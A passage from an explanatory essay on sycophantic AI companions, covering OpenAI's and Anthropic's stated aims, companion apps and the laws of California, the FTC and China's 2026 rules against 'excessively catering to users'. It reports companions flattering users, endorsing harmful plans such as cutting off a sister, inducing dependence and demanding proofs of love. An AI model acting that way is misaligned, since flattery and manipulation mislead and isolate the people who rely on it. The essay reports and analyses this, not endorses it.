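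### What companies fix and what they leave open

OpenAI lets users set ChatGPT's warmth to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates this option to December 2025, about a month after OpenAI added the styles Professional, Candid and Quirky. Candid appears under "Base style and tone", and a candid tone doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will disagree with the user.

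In OpenAI's examples, the warmer and cooler replies give similar tips for a job interview, but the warmer one begins "You've got this," which the model can't verify. People don't mind this before an interview, but if Dana said she was cutting off her sister, the same words would endorse her plan.

OpenAI also says it will not use system messages to make ChatGPT intentionally less objective, and that it aims to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Its *Model Spec* (2025) also commits it to telling people about the important rules behind its models' behaviour. These commitments address the causes of the pleaser problem more directly than a warmth menu does, but they are hard for outsiders to check, and OpenAI has to decide which time spent in conversation is beneficial. The company describes the Model Spec as partly a target and accepts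 that its released models don't yet fully follow it. It has published tests that track how closely they do.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets similar aims. Businesses can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support and help them find other sources of it. These are still only aims, and the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested hardly reduced sycophancy.

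The dedicated apps fix different settings. Nomi fixes a companion's key traits once the user has created it, but these traits, such as "flirty" and "shy", have nothing to do with honesty. Naveed and Fain's objective persona mostly held firm under pressure, so developers have some choice over whether a companion affirms whatever a user says. Nomi's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, was therefore too pessimistic when he told Axios that AI models have no "internal concept of truth" and affirm whatever a user tells them.

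Replika promises a companion that takes the user's side, and it gives users access to only part of the companion's memory. Character.AI has focused on age, announcing in late 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats. That restricts who can have a companion there, but it doesn't make adults' companions less agreeable.

### What the law covers

American law mostly doesn't regulate how agreeable a companion can be. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators also need protocols to prevent content that promotes suicide or self-harm. For users they know are minors, they must provide a break reminder every three hours and safeguards against sexually explicit material, as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a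 New Line Between Tools and Relationships* explains.

The devoted Tom could comply with all of this and still encourage Dana to cut Kate off. Feng and colleagues note that the women they interviewed already knew their companions were AI, and in one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a reply as AI-written didn't weaken the effect of flattery. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 go a little further by covering manipulative tactics such as simulated abandonment, but only for minors.

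In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information on companion chatbots. It asked how they evaluate safety, limit harm to children and teenagers, and inform users and parents about risks. The orders didn't require any company to change its product. According to Just Security, the inquiry had not led to a rule, settlement or enforcement action by August 2026.

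China has gone much further. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison based on a draft of the Chinese rules, 辛 (2026) traces the difference to how each country views users. American lawmakers let people decide how intimate to be with an AI and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and try to build social values into the design.

The final rules, which five Chinese agencies issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They exclude customer service, study aids and work assistants that don't do this, and probably don't apply to providers abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

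Article 8 is the only provision in any of these laws that names something like the pleaser problem. It prohibits "excessively catering to users", but translations differ on what else a regulator would have to show. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins catering, inducing dependence and undermining real relationships with "or", which suggests that excessive flattery is enough. Latham & Watkins use "and". City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also connects them, so that the offence is catering that induces dependence and damages the user's relationships. On that reading, a regulator would have to show that Tom had flattered Dana, made her dependent and harmed her relationship with Kate.

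Other articles turn some of the practical measures into law:

- Providers may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold her back by continuing the conversation.
- Users can copy and delete their chat records. The text doesn't make clear whether this includes a companion's own conclusions about them.
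- After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind users of the time.
- Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

Enforcement may be weaker on flattery than on the other requirements. Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The required topics include crises, training data, hours of use and the protection of minors, but there is no separate heading for dependence or excessive agreement. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, so a big company has more to fear from an order to suspend the service.

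The most visible response so far has been to remove companions. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down their user-made personas around the day the rules took effect, after about ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so. Some parents were relieved, but other people mourned the abrupt loss of personas they had modelled on dead relatives, or of a lover they had talked to every day for two years.

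ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang, where a companion had asked one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees to prove her love every morning. Smaller apps also kept running, so some users may have moved to companions that are no less agreeable. Doubao and Qwen kept their general assistants, and the rules don't make clear how to classify an assistant that gradually becomes a companion, as Vera's did after she asked it about dog food.
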